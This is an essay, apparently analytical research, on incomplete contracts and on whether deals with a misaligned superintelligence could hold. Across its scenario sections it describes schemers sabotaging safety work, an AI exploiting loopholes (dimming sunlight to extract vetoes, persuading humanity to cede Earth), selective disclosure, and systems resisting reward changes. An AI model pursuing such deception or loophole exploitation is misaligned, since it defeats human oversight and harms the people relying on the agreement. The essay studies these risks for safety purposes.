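# Incomplete contracts and literal compliance in agreements with superintelligent AI

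## Agreements with a superintelligence, and keeping the letter while defeating the purpose

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, including planning, persuasion and legal argument. Many researchers worry that developers could build one whose aims differ from human aims, which is called misalignment. One idea for living alongside such a system is to make a deal in which humans give the AI something it wants, and in return the AI helps with something humans want, or at least doesn't interfere with it.

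Any written agreement will leave some cases uncovered, because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. Between people of roughly equal ability, these gaps mostly lead to lawsuits. A party that can out-plan and out-argue everyone on the other side could do more harm, by honouring every written term while still taking away what the other side signed the agreement to protect.

### Who has proposed such agreements

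The most developed proposal is Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), which argues that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Under present law an AI is its developer's property, and a developer that finds its AI misaligned will want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI can foresee this, so it does best to attack first, and the developer, foreseeing that, does best to attack before the AI can. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do, while a one-sided attack gives the attacker 5,000 and the victim nothing.

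Salib and Goldstein reject a contract not to attack, because after a breach there would be no court left to sue in and perhaps nobody left to bring the suit. They propose many small bargains instead. For example, some people give an AI computing power to use as it likes, the AI designs them a vaccine, and a court awards damages if either side fails to perform. In their model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 of them the total passes the 5,000 that a surprise attack would have brought, and both sides do better to keep trading.

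In each bargain in the model, the seller can either deliver or not deliver. The model leaves out the case where an AI delivers something that fits the contract's description of a vaccine but is useless to the buyers.

In June 2025, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny and two co-authors, which considers a narrower deal with a weaker AI. "Schemers" are AIs that secretly work against their developers. The paper imagines a model in March 2028 that has taken over a company's software engineering, quietly sabotages safety research when it can, and knows that it would lose an open fight. The company offers to donate money to a foundation that will look after the AI's interests. In exchange, the AI demonstrates its own misalignment, stops the sabotage and reports the security holes it knows about. Most of the money would stay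 in escrow, perhaps for years, until people have better tools for checking whether the AI kept its side. After that, the AI may spend it freely "as long as it isn't harmful", a phrase the two parties could read differently.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have tried a small version of such an agreement. They gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, and coupled the objection with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a journalist's overview of the field, the model took the deal more than three-quarters of the time, and the researchers paid. Offering the money changed the model's behaviour no more than offering to bring its objection to Fish directly.

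More sweepingly, *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract", a new social order in which humans and AIs both have rights and obligations. All of these schemes make the AI a party. That sets them apart from treaties *about* AI, such as the draft that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes, in which states promise one another to monitor large clusters of AI chips. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California.)

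### How far up the proposals reach

None of this helps much if the schemes stop working before superintelligence arrives, and their own proponents think that at some point they do.

The Redwood Research post concerns "early" AIs, meaning those with no more than about a 1 percent chance of ending up with significant control of the future. The post concedes that a powerful AI with large ambitions "will just ignore the offer" and try to take over. To interest it, people might have to offer a substantial fraction of control over the future. The post makes a partial exception for AIs that value each further gain less than the one before, which might still want a deal when they are powerful.

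Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful, arguing that trade can survive even when AIs are better than humans at every task. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers more efficiently than people could, but every hour of computing it uses to steer repair robots is an hour not spent on primes, so it pays people to do the repairs. This works if the AI is short of chips, which people don't need to stay alive. If it is short of energy, it competes with people for the same resource, and its best course is to seize the world's power production and let them "starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein also accept that rights would make no difference if an AI could win a war with trivial losses and had nothing to gain from trade. They think an AI would have to be very powerful to reach that point, but a superintelligence might be powerful enough.

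A deal can also hold and still be a bad one. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that for humans this could be less than they had before AI existed. Take an AI that neither cares about people nor needs anything from them. In Mohseni's model, humans need some share $x_h$ of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and if the talks fail, the AI loses a fraction $\gamma$ of what it could produce with all resources. There is a bargain that leaves humans better off than before, and that the AI prefers to conflict, only when $x_h < \gamma$. Suppose AI has made resources ten times as productive in human hands. Then $x_h$ is one tenth, and people must be able to threaten more than a tenth of the AI's potential output. The condition gets harder to meet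 as the AI grows more capable, because the same amount of damage is a smaller fraction of a larger output.

Mohseni worries about bad terms. A different worry applies even to good terms, which would protect humans well if the AI respected their purpose. The AI could follow them literally and still defeat that purpose.

Good terms do nothing unless the AI has a reason to keep them. The assumption here is that it would lose more than it gained from any breach that somebody could prove. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives several reasons why this might be true even of a misaligned superintelligence: people might be able to impose sanctions, move to a rival AI, or refuse to produce things it will want from them later. Whether these pressures would bind it, and whether people could detect a breach, are separate questions. Even if both hold, the penalty applies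 only to a *provable* breach. In Thompson's simplest model, the AI prefers unpunished theft to honest trade, and honest trade to punished theft. An AI that finds a way of taking things that the wording doesn't count as theft therefore gets its preferred outcome without a penalty.

### Letter, purpose and loophole

The *letter* of an agreement is what its written terms require. Its *purpose*, or spirit, is what the parties meant it to achieve. *Literal compliance* is conduct that satisfies the written terms while defeating the purpose, and a *loophole* is a gap or ambiguity in the terms that allows this.

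Transformer gives a small example of the problem. Suppose a developer offers an AI 5,000 dollars for every piece of verifiable evidence that it has schemed in the past. The developer wants to find out about old schemes and prevent new ones, but the AI could go on scheming and save the evidence to sell later. The evidence would be genuine, so the developer would owe the money.

A larger example makes it easier to see how this might go with a superintelligence. Call it the reserve agreement. It is invented, and nobody has proposed it:

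> The AI may use all matter and energy beyond Earth. It shall not enter Earth or its atmosphere, remove matter from them, or kill or injure any human being.

Its purpose is to ensure that humanity keeps and governs a habitable home. The bargain seems good for both sides. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so the AI gives up almost nothing, and people keep everywhere they have ever lived. But it is the sort of grand settlement that Salib and Goldstein think no ordinary court could enforce, which is why so much depends on the assumption about provable breach.

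The reserve agreement could fail in ways that don't involve loopholes. If the AI lands mining machines in the Sahara, that is an open breach, and the only question is what anyone can do about it. If it slips dust-sized machines into the Pacific and falsifies the satellite data, that is a hidden breach, which the terms clearly cover but which is hard to detect. The two sides might also honestly misunderstand each other. For example, the AI might park a station 300 kilometres up, following the common convention that space begins at 100 kilometres, while the humans took "atmosphere" to include any height at which thin air still drags on a satellite. Once someone points out the difference, an AI acting honestly will move the station or ask to renegotiate.

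From outside, literal compliance can look exactly like an honest misunderstanding. An AI that knew all along what the humans meant could use another reading of their wording to put the same station at the same height, setting up the very thing they had signed the agreement to prevent. Only its knowledge and intent would be different, and these are hard to prove about anyone, especially a mind that argues better than its judges. Many legal systems deal with such conduct between people through a duty of good faith, which requires the parties to respect an agreement's purpose as well as its letter, but the reserve agreement contains no such duty.

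### Three ways around the reserve agreement

The AI may use all energy beyond Earth, which includes sunlight that has not yet reached Earth. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to leave a gap on purpose for Earth to get any light, and no term obliges it to. If the gap is slightly too small, the light dims by a few percent and harvests fail in the colder countries. The AI could then offer to send the warmth back with mirrors in exchange for concessions, such as a veto over energy policy this decade and a veto over who holds office in the next. It would have sent no machine into the atmosphere and removed no matter from it. If people went hungry, the AI could argue that it killed nobody, since it merely declined to give away energy that the agreement had granted it, and offered that energy on terms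 that some governments refused. Salib and Goldstein's energy-starved AI had to seize the power stations, but this one could soon end human self-government while leaving every power station on Earth in human hands.

The loophole there is an omission, because the drafters thought about soil, air and bodies but took the Sun for granted. Other loopholes come from the words the drafters did write.

The drafters of an agreement may see no need to define "human being" when everyone they have ever met is plainly one. Suppose that, some generations later, a billion people live as software copies of human brains, running on computers in orbit, while others carry so many genetic changes that they can no longer have children with unaltered people. The agreement lets the AI use matter beyond Earth, and it takes the orbiting computers apart for their metal. Because the agreement doesn't define "human being",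 it doesn't settle whether the AI has just killed a billion of them.

A narrow definition of "human" leaves the billion in orbit unprotected, but the AI could exploit a generous definition too. It could grow people from human DNA somewhere beyond Earth, raise them to share its aims, and let them emigrate to Earth on ships that humans own and fly. The ban on entry applies only to the AI, and any generous definition would count these emigrants as human, with as good a claim as anyone to settle, stand for office and vote.

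The AI can get Earth's owners to release it from its promise not to enter, without straining the meaning of any word in the agreement. Nothing in the agreement stops it from talking to people, and such a ban would be hard to add because the parties need to talk in order to trade or settle disputes. So the AI builds settlements elsewhere, where the weather is better and people live much longer. It buys land on Earth at generous prices through human agents, and it answers every argument for staying better than anyone can answer the arguments for leaving. Eighty years later, the remaining governments hold a vote and count the ballots honestly, and a large majority chooses to hand over the planet. The AI waits for this consent before it enters Earth.

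Whether the AI has defeated the purpose is harder to say here than with the sunlight or the orbiting computers. The purpose has two parts, a habitable home and self-government, and in this story people used their self-government to give away their home. A term that forbade them ever to sell or leave would protect the home but take away some of their self-government. Ideally, we could distinguish a decision that people reached freely from one that a vastly better persuader arranged for them. But the ballots would look the same, and anyone judging them would have been listening to that persuader for eighty years.

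## Why no agreement covers every case

Drafters could close every loophole if they could write what economists call a complete contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Economists call each possible circumstance a state of the world. Formally, a complete contract is a function $f$ that assigns to each state $\theta$ an action $f(\theta)$ that the parties can take in that state. An incomplete contract omits some states or covers them so unclearly that the parties could disagree about what it requires.

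A complete contract would be extremely long. If only fifty yes-or-no facts matter to the parties, they can combine in $2^{50}$ ways, about a quadrillion, and the contract needs an answer for each. Real contracts stay short by giving one answer for a huge number of combinations, and that answer is wrong for some of them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The parties probably didn't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

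### Where the gaps come from

The most obvious reason is that people don't think of everything. The reserve agreement's drafters, for example, forgot about the Sun. More effort helps, but nobody can check for cases that never occurred to anyone.

Each extra clause also takes time to think through, negotiate and write down, and it gives the parties another thing to dispute and a court another thing to get wrong. A landlord and a tenant could agree on what happens if a meteorite hits the boiler, but that is too unlikely to justify the time. The parties to a treaty that affects a whole planet should be willing to spend much longer on unlikely events, but they too will stop at some point.

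Other circumstances are easy to recognise but hard to describe. The American judge Potter Stewart wrote in 1964 that he might never be able to define hard-core pornography, but that he knew it when he saw it. Tirole (1999) writes in *Incomplete Contracts*, a survey that began as a lecture, that he accepted the invitation to speak without a precise definition of a proper lecture on the topic.

Anderlini and Felli (1994) formalize this difficulty in *Incomplete written contracts*. They treat a written contract as an algorithm, a finite procedure that takes a description of the state and returns what the parties must do. There are infinitely many finite contracts, but there are even more possible agreements, just as there are more real numbers than whole numbers. So some agreements have no written form. This alone does little harm. If small changes in the outcome make only small differences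 to the parties, they can write a finite contract whose expected value is as close as they like to that of the ideal one. In Anderlini and Felli's model, this approximation fails only when the parties must also *choose* their contract by an algorithm.

Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli later found a case in which the staircase doesn't work. In *Undescribable Contingencies* (2003), two people want to insure each other against some event $Z$. Every state has an infinite list of features, and a contract can mention only finitely many of them. The paper constructs $Z$ so that $\mu(Z \mid A) = \mu(Z)$ for every set of states $A$ that a contract could describe, where $\mu$ stands for probability. This means no finite description helps anyone guess whether $Z$ has happened. Both people know how likely $Z$ is and what it would cost them, and a court could recognise it afterwards, yet no contract they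 could write would be better than having none. The result depends on an odd kind of probability, in which the chances of infinitely many separate events needn't add up to the chance that one of them happens, and the paper proves that any model of this sort needs it. Perfect indescribability is therefore an extreme case, and more often a longer contract is better.

But "better" here means better on average when chance picks the state. A long contract can still prescribe a terrible outcome in a small set of states. That hardly matters in a contract about storm damage, because storms happen regardless of how the clauses are drafted. In the reserve agreement, the AI decides where the collectors go, so it strongly influences which state comes about and could bring about one that the contract handles badly.

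The last cause is lack of proof. A fact is *verifiable* if someone can prove it to whoever enforces the agreement. A restaurant owner and a cook may both know that the cook has stopped trying but be unable to prove it to a judge, so a clause that makes the cook's pay depend on trying is of little use. Similarly, the humans could add a clause to the reserve agreement that forbids the AI to manipulate voters, but even if everyone eventually realised that it had done so, they might have no evidence to show a court.

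Parties also sometimes leave gaps on purpose. They may expect to renegotiate once they know more, or trust a court to fill the gap sensibly. Or one party may have noticed the gap and kept quiet.

### Who decides what the agreement leaves open

When a case arises that an agreement doesn't cover, somebody still has to decide what happens. The right to make that decision is called a *residual control right*. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) uses this idea to explain what it means to own something. A contract lists some rights over an asset, and the owner is whoever has bought all the rest. If you rent a car and the contract doesn't mention repainting it, the rental company decides whether you may.

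Hart's Nobel prize lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), illustrates the theory with a power plant that burns coal from the mine next door. A long-term contract fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal, but the two owners can't list every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine and more expensive to burn, and the contract allows it. In what economists call hold-up, the mine's owner can now demand a high price for cleaner coal, because the plant would otherwise have to haul it from far away.

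This does damage even if everyone sees it coming. Suppose the plant's owner could install a special boiler that costs 20 and adds 30 of value, provided that the mine supplies the right coal. Building it would create a net gain of 10. But by the time the two owners bargain over the coal, the 20 is already spent, so they bargain over the full 30. If they split it equally, the plant's owner gets 15 after paying 20. Anyone who foresees that loss of 5 won't build the boiler. If the plant's owner also owns the mine, there is nobody to bargain with. The owner can order the right coal, keep the 30, and end up 10 ahead, and so builds the boiler.

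The owners could instead sign a contract in which the mine's owner pays for part of the boiler in advance. That works only if a court can tell whether the plant's owner installed a boiler that burns this mine's coal well.

Giving one side control takes it away from the other. Suppose the mine's manager, who owns the mine, has an idea that would take 40 worth of effort to develop and would save 60. As the owner, the manager keeps the 60 and gains 20. After selling the mine and staying on as an employee, the manager would need the new owner's permission to use the idea and might have to give up half the savings to get it. The remaining 30 wouldn't cover the effort, so the manager wouldn't develop the idea. Selling the mine would then gain the 10 from the boiler but lose the 20 from the idea, and the two owners would do better to stay separate. Roughly, the theory implies that control should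 go to the side whose unverifiable investments add more to the joint total.

Hart's other main example is close to literal compliance. American governments sign detailed contracts with private prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care, education and much else. Hart and two co-authors argued in 1997 that these contracts leave large gaps in what they require on the quality of the guards and their use of force. A company can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards without breaching its contract. Hart cites evidence that private prisons are more violent than public ones.

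Under the reserve agreement, the AI holds the residual rights over sunlight. The agreement divides control by place, so the AI decides how much light gets past its collectors. Humans decide what happens on the ground, but nearly everything they do there depends on that light. They rely on the AI for it as the power plant relies on the mine, and they have no other source, even a distant one.

Some of the harm would come before the AI dimmed anything. A farmer who could spend 20 on irrigation to raise the value of the harvests by 30 would have to consider that the AI might one day charge 15 for the light needed to grow them. Anyone planting a forest or building a city would face the same risk.

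In the economists' models, lost investment is the only harm. Once bargaining starts, both sides can see what the contract left out, and they reach an efficient deal, meaning that no other deal would be better for both. An efficient deal can still be bad for people. For example, it could give them their warmth back and give the AI a veto over who holds office.

The drafters could have given humans the right to all the sunlight that would reach Earth if nothing blocked it, so that the AI would need their permission to dim it. But this right might be weaker than it looked. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from a 1997 economic model between formal authority, the right to make a choice, and real authority, the capacity to make it happen. Humans would have formal authority over the sunlight, but the AI would run the collectors and know much better than any human what the collectors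 were doing.

### Whether the parties can fill the gaps later

In the late 1990s, some economists began to doubt that indescribable circumstances were a good explanation for incomplete contracts. In the boiler example, the plant's owner supposedly can't describe the right coal in advance, but knows that the boiler will add 30 and that bargaining will leave 15. Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that people who can foresee their payoffs that well can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

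Tirole's survey gives a simple example about research, to which I have added numbers. A laboratory could spend 20 to develop an invention worth 30 to a customer. Nobody can describe the invention in advance, because the research has yet to discover it. But the two can agree that the laboratory will describe the invention once it has one, and that the customer will either buy it for 24 or refuse it and pay nothing. The customer will buy an invention worth 30 and refuse a useless one. The laboratory expects to earn 4 more than it spends, so it does the research.

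It gets harder when the price should depend on something that only the two parties know, such as what it costs to dig clean coal. Hart explains how a contract could get at this with a game of announcements and challenges:

1. The mine's manager announces a cost, say 100.
2. The plant's owner either accepts this figure or challenges it by naming a lower one, say 60.
3. After a challenge, the manager pays a large fine to a third party, and then gets an offer to sell the coal at the halfway price of 80.
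4. If the manager sells, the plant's owner collects the fine. If the manager refuses, the plant's owner has to pay a large fine as well.

If the manager's cost really is 100, selling at 80 would lose 20, so the manager refuses and the plant's owner regrets the challenge. If the cost is 60, the manager gains 20 by selling, but doing so reveals the lie. Both can work this out beforehand, so the manager tells the truth, the owner doesn't challenge, nobody pays a fine, and the court never has to look at the mine's accounts.

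Maskin and Tirole's full version handles circumstances that the parties couldn't describe beforehand. Once those circumstances arise, one party announces a list of everything the two could do and what each option is worth to each of them. The other can challenge the list, for example by producing an option missing from it. Under fairly general conditions, the parties get the same payoffs as if they could have described everything at the start.

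The "irrelevance theorem" is narrower than its nickname might suggest. It shows that being unable to describe contingencies in advance doesn't make the outcome worse, but Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, stresses that the contract may still be incomplete because some facts remain unverifiable. In cases the theorem doesn't cover, being unable to describe contingencies can make the outcome worse, and Maskin and Tirole give an example. Suppose a component comes out blue if the worker tried hard and red otherwise, and nobody cares about the colour for its own sake. A contract that mentions colours can pay for blue. If nobody foresaw the colours, no game played afterwards can make pay depend on them, because such games can only detect differences that affect somebody's preferences.

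The main reply, Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1998), depends on renegotiation. Their earlier paper, *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), had argued that the parties' freedom to replace a contract severely limits how the original can provide for its own revision. In the laboratory example, the customer can refuse the invention, pretending that it is useless. The old contract has then ended with the invention unsold, and both sides would gain from a new deal. If they split the 30 equally, the customer pays 15 instead of 24, and the laboratory loses 5. Tirole shows that if the two can always renegotiate, no contract gets the laboratory more than half the value, which is less than the two thirds it needs to cover its costs.

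Renegotiation also undermines the fines. Just before one party pays a fine to an outsider, both would rather split the money between themselves. If they do, the accused party may profit when an accusation fails, and so may arrange for a true one to fail. Hart and Moore, and separately the economist Ilya Segal, built models with very many possible states in which such games are no better than having no contract.

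Maskin and Tirole thought that determined parties could bind themselves to their original contract. They could register it publicly, with a clause that lets either party collect a large penalty from the other by reporting a secret second deal. Maskin also proposed a substitute for the fine on a failed challenge. The challenger tosses a coin and either pays the other party a huge sum or receives the same sum from them. The other party gains nothing on average, so they have no reason to make a true challenge fail, but a challenger who dislikes risk will want to avoid the toss.

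Hart later conceded a good deal of this. The reply assumes that the parties don't mind risk, can't use outsiders, and can always renegotiate. In his lecture, Hart called these assumptions strong and said he was uncomfortable with them. But he also noted that eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, there was no known case of anyone using their games, which he explained by saying that real people aren't fully rational. Maskin had already granted that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs. So the two sides ended up fairly close, with both looking to the limits of human reasoning to explain the gaps in real contracts.

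### Which premises fail with a superintelligence

A superintelligence wouldn't have those limits, or at least not nearly as badly, but the humans across the table still would.

Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties can foresee their possible payoffs and agree on the odds. The people who sign the reserve agreement would have to estimate the probability that somebody will charge them for daylight. They would also have to know roughly what the AI wants and how strongly, since the contract has to cover its payoffs as well as theirs. I can't see how they could do either with any confidence, and this seems to be the premise that fails most clearly.

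The theorem also requires that both parties learn afterwards which state they are in, and that a court can tell which actions are feasible. Suppose the AI announces that it can let through at most 97 percent of the usual sunlight. The humans could challenge this by producing a layout of collectors that lets all of it through. But they might need engineering that only the AI understands to find one, and the court would need the same engineering to check it. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that their theorem still holds when each side has private information. That wouldn't help the humans much, because the theorem only compares a world in which the parties can describe circumstances beforehand with one in which they can't, and people who know far less than the AI could do badly in both.

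The games use ruinous penalties to deter false challenges. This works as long as challengers know when they are right. An AI that could mislead people about the facts could tempt them into a false challenge, and after being penalized they might never dare to challenge it again. Maskin's coin toss has a similar problem. Humans who had to stake a large part of what they own would strongly dislike the toss, but an AI that values twice the resources exactly twice as much wouldn't mind it.

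Finally, the parties must be able to rule out renegotiation or make it harmless. If the AI has dimmed the light and harvests are failing, a clause against new deals forbids the quickest way to get the light back. People would beg for an exception, and the AI could count on that when deciding how much to dim the light.

### The same gaps in AI reward functions

People who train AI systems have a version of the drafters' problem. In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function, which gives a score to whatever the system might do in any situation, and the system learns to get high scores. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around hitting the same targets without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete.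 They match the causes one by one:

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions go wrong |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of everything | The designers can't think of everything, so the system has harmful side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| Nobody can describe the relevant fact, or verify it | Nobody knows how to make a system learn the relevant thing |
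| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party to fill gaps | The designers expect a third party to fill gaps |
| A party behaves strategically | The designers hide information from the system, or the system acts to preserve its current reward |

The first two rows match closely. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path because its designers didn't consider vases. A human mover with an equally brief contract would walk around it, since law and custom supply the missing term. The third row matches less closely, because better algorithms may solve a learning problem but won't necessarily give a court evidence that doesn't exist.

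The last row is the weakest, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield more or less acknowledge, because designers and machines don't bargain over reward functions. Designers do sometimes hide information from a system, for instance so that what it learns in one setting carries over better to another. It would be more worrying if a future system expected humans to rewrite its reward and hid information from them to prevent the change.

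More fundamentally, an employee arrives with their own aims, and the employer has to pay them to pursue someone else's, whereas a designed system is supposed to have the goal its designer gives it. If that goal is wrong, the designer can in theory change it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that this stops being true once a system is powerful enough to resist the change, and that humans might then have to buy it out, as they would the other party to a contract. The reserve agreement starts from that situation, with an AI that already has its own aims.

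When an agent's unverifiable decisions matter most, economists' standard remedy is to sell the firm to the agent. For a designed system, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret this as giving it the true human goal, so that it cares about everything the owner would care about. With a misaligned superintelligence, the sale would be a literal transfer of ownership. Its decisions would probably add more to the joint total than human decisions in almost every field, so the economists' rule would give it control of almost everything, including the sunlight. Humans would receive their share as a payment in advance, and would have to work out a fair price from their knowledge of the past while the buyer knew far more about what the planet could become.

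## When one party foresees far more than the other

In most of the models so far, both parties overlook the same things. Neither the mine's owner nor the power plant's owner thought of ash when they signed, so neither could plan to profit from it. But in the reserve agreement, the AI probably did think of the sunlight that the humans forgot.

*Unequal awareness* means that one party can think of circumstances or actions that never occur to the other. It differs from private information, which economists have studied for much longer. The seller of a used car may know that it was once in a crash. A buyer who doesn't know this still knows that cars crash, and so can ask, demand a warranty or offer less money. An unaware buyer would not think to ask, because the possibility of a crash has never occurred to them.

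The difference matters most when the better-informed party says nothing. Suppose inspectors give every restaurant a hygiene grade, and each restaurant chooses whether to display it. Those with an A display it. Diners then assume that an empty window means a B or worse, so restaurants with a B display theirs too, and so on down the scale until only the worst hide their grade, which diners can guess. But a tourist who has never heard of hygiene grades learns nothing from an empty window. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) reports that Schipper and two co-authors proved this for disclosure in general, and that Schipper and another colleague tested it experimentally.

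Auster (2012), in *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard*, represents an unaware person's picture of the world as a smaller version of the real one. If two yes-or-no facts matter, there are four possible states, but someone who has thought of only one fact sees two. They take the answer to the other for granted without noticing, which is different from judging the missing states unlikely. In Auster's model they also believe their picture is complete, so it can't occur to them that the other party knows of something more.

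### When it pays to keep quiet

Auster's example is a firm that hires a manager. The owner knows that one of the firm's products might turn out to harm people's health, which would force the firm to recall it. The manager has never thought of this. The owner writes the contract and can either mention recalls or leave them out.

Suppose the manager would do the job carefully for a guaranteed 100. The owner can't see how careful the manager is, so part of the pay has to depend on sales. The manager dislikes that risk, which pushes the average pay up to 104. If the owner keeps quiet about recalls, the contract can promise a payment for every result the manager has thought of and nothing for any other result. The manager assumes no other result will happen. If the chance of a recall is 10 percent, the manager expects 104 on average but gets only 104 × 0.9 = 93.6. A manager who knew about recalls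 would refuse any contract worth less than 100 on average, so the owner gains by keeping quiet.

Sometimes the owner does better by mentioning recalls. Suppose a careful manager has a recall 1 percent of the time and a careless one 21 percent. If the owner says nothing, the average cost is now 104 × 0.99, or about 103. If the owner mentions recalls, the contract can offer a flat wage of about 102 and nothing after a recall, which gives the manager a strong reason to be careful and lowers the average cost to about 101. Auster's general result is that the aware party reveals circumstances that are improbable but give good evidence of how hard the other party worked.

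This is discouraging for the humans. The more probable an event is, the more the aware party gains by not mentioning it, and an AI that plans to dim the light knows that dimming is almost certain.

Even a careful manager could accept the contract. Auster shows that an unaware party can study it closely and find nothing suspicious, as long as the owner makes a profit and wants careful work in the world as that party understands it. If there were no recalls, this would be the best contract for the owner to offer.

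Competition can lead the parties who foresee more to disclose what they know. If several firms want the same manager, one of them can win by pointing out what the others' contracts leave out, and in Auster's model, with enough firms, the manager ends up fully informed. Humans who bargain with a single superintelligence don't benefit from such competition. If there were several, one might expose a loophole in another's contract to win the deal, though it might gain more by agreeing with its rival to keep the loophole secret.

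The aware party can also mislead the other through what it does reveal. Auster describes a 2012 model by Filiz-Ozbay in which an insurer knows of dangers that a customer hasn't considered. Once the insurer mentions a danger, the customer has to guess how likely it is, and may guess badly. If the news would frighten the customer into overpaying, the insurer gains by mentioning it. In a version of Auster's own model, the less aware party owns the risky project, and the other party gains by mentioning what could go wrong with it, because going without a deal then looks worse to the owner. An AI could do the same without lying, by warning people about asteroids it could deflect while never mentioning its collectors.

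People can also be unaware of their own options. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) models workers who do a decent job out of habit, such as someone who keeps their tools in good condition and has never thought of doing less. A contract that rewarded tool care would make this worker realize they could do less, and the employer would then have to pay enough to make the care worthwhile. If the worker's habit is close enough to what the employer wants, leaving tool care out of the contract is cheaper. When employers can't tell which workers are aware of the choice, they leave it out if most are unaware and include it if most are aware. Nobody exploits the unaware workers in this model, since they know how satisfied they will be with the job.

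An AI could have the same reason to leave something out. Suppose humans could cheaply wreck its collectors by scattering gravel along their orbits. A clause forbidding this would reveal the method to every government, so the AI might prefer to omit it and hope that nobody has the idea.

In all these models, the more aware party writes the contract. Francetich and Schipper study contracts written by the less aware party, which is closer to an agreement that humans draft with an AI. A government buys from a contractor without knowing the contractor's costs, and it has never thought of some possible costs. If it has overlooked only high costs, contractors with those costs will tell it, because otherwise it will offer too little for them to accept. If it has overlooked only low costs, no contractor will mention them, not even one whose own costs are high, because the government would then suspect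 every contractor of having low costs. By the same logic, an AI would readily explain why a job is harder than people think, but would not tell them why it is easier.

### Suspecting a gap without finding it

People who signed a treaty with a superintelligence would be unlikely to think they had thought of everything. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) models such parties, who are "unaware, but aware that they are unaware".

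In the model, a buyer and a seller can contract for a known design, but the buyer may need a different one that nobody has described yet. Before signing, either party can spend time and money on thinking, and may discover the better design. Describing it to the other party reveals that the known design is wrong.

Suppose the right design is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 40 to make. If the known design is wrong, it is worth only 60 until the seller repairs it, which costs 10. The two split all gains equally. If the buyer were certain that the design was right, the price would be 70. A buyer who has thought about it and found no flaw might still see a 20 percent chance that it is wrong, which lowers the price to 66.

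Now suppose the seller knows that the design is wrong. If the seller says so, it can sell the right design for 70 and make a profit of 30. If it keeps quiet, it sells the wrong design for 66, waits for the buyer to discover the problem, and then charges 25 for the repair, for a profit of 41. The buyer then ends up with 9 instead of 30.

In general, the seller does better to conceal the problem if

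$$\Delta - a \ge \hat{\rho}\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is what the buyer loses from an unrepaired design, $a$ is the cost of repair, and $\hat{\rho}$ is the probability that the buyer still gives to the design being wrong. With the numbers above, the seller speaks up only if the buyer is already more than 75 percent sure that something is wrong.

Tirole notes that the model also applies when a seller finds a way to meet the contract's requirements that is cheaper but worse for the buyer. The buyer then has to pay extra to get the spirit of the contract as well as its letter. The AI in the reserve agreement acts like this seller when it dims the Sun and then offers to send the warmth back with mirrors.

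If the humans' suspicion is far above 75 percent, the model seems to predict that the AI would confess. But in the basic model, a confession ends the buyer's suspicion and the seller gets the full price, whereas an AI that revealed one loophole would leave people wondering about the next. Tirole considers a variant in which each improved design may have its own flaw. The buyer then puts less effort into thinking at each stage, because finding one flaw doesn't rule out another.

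Tirole finds that buyers often think too much before signing. If repairs cost nothing, a wrong design only moves money from the buyer to the seller, so any effort to avoid it is wasted from their joint point of view. This doesn't carry over well to the reserve agreement, because people have no obvious reason to count a misaligned AI's gains as making up for their own losses. They should keep searching for loopholes as long as they expect to benefit. They would probably have to search alone, since the parties in Tirole's model tend to look for bad news about their own side of the deal.

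The buyer's other protection is the discount. A buyer who seems inexperienced gets a bigger one, so Tirole concludes that it is best to be bright and not look it. Humans could likewise demand generous terms to make up for whatever they have missed. But the buyer in the model knows how much a wrong design would cost, whereas humans wouldn't know whether a loophole would lose them a few harvests or their independence. An AI that gained control of Earth could also take back anything it had given them.

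Parties may also avoid a topic that both have thought of. Suppose a builder asks for a clause about who pays if the walls crack. The customer already knew that walls can crack, but now wonders why this builder brought it up. A builder with sound walls can leave the clause out to save the lawyer's fee, and one with bad walls may leave it out too, to avoid suspicion. Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling*, proves that if clauses cost something to draft or enforce, private information leads parties to write less complete contracts than they would if both knew everything.

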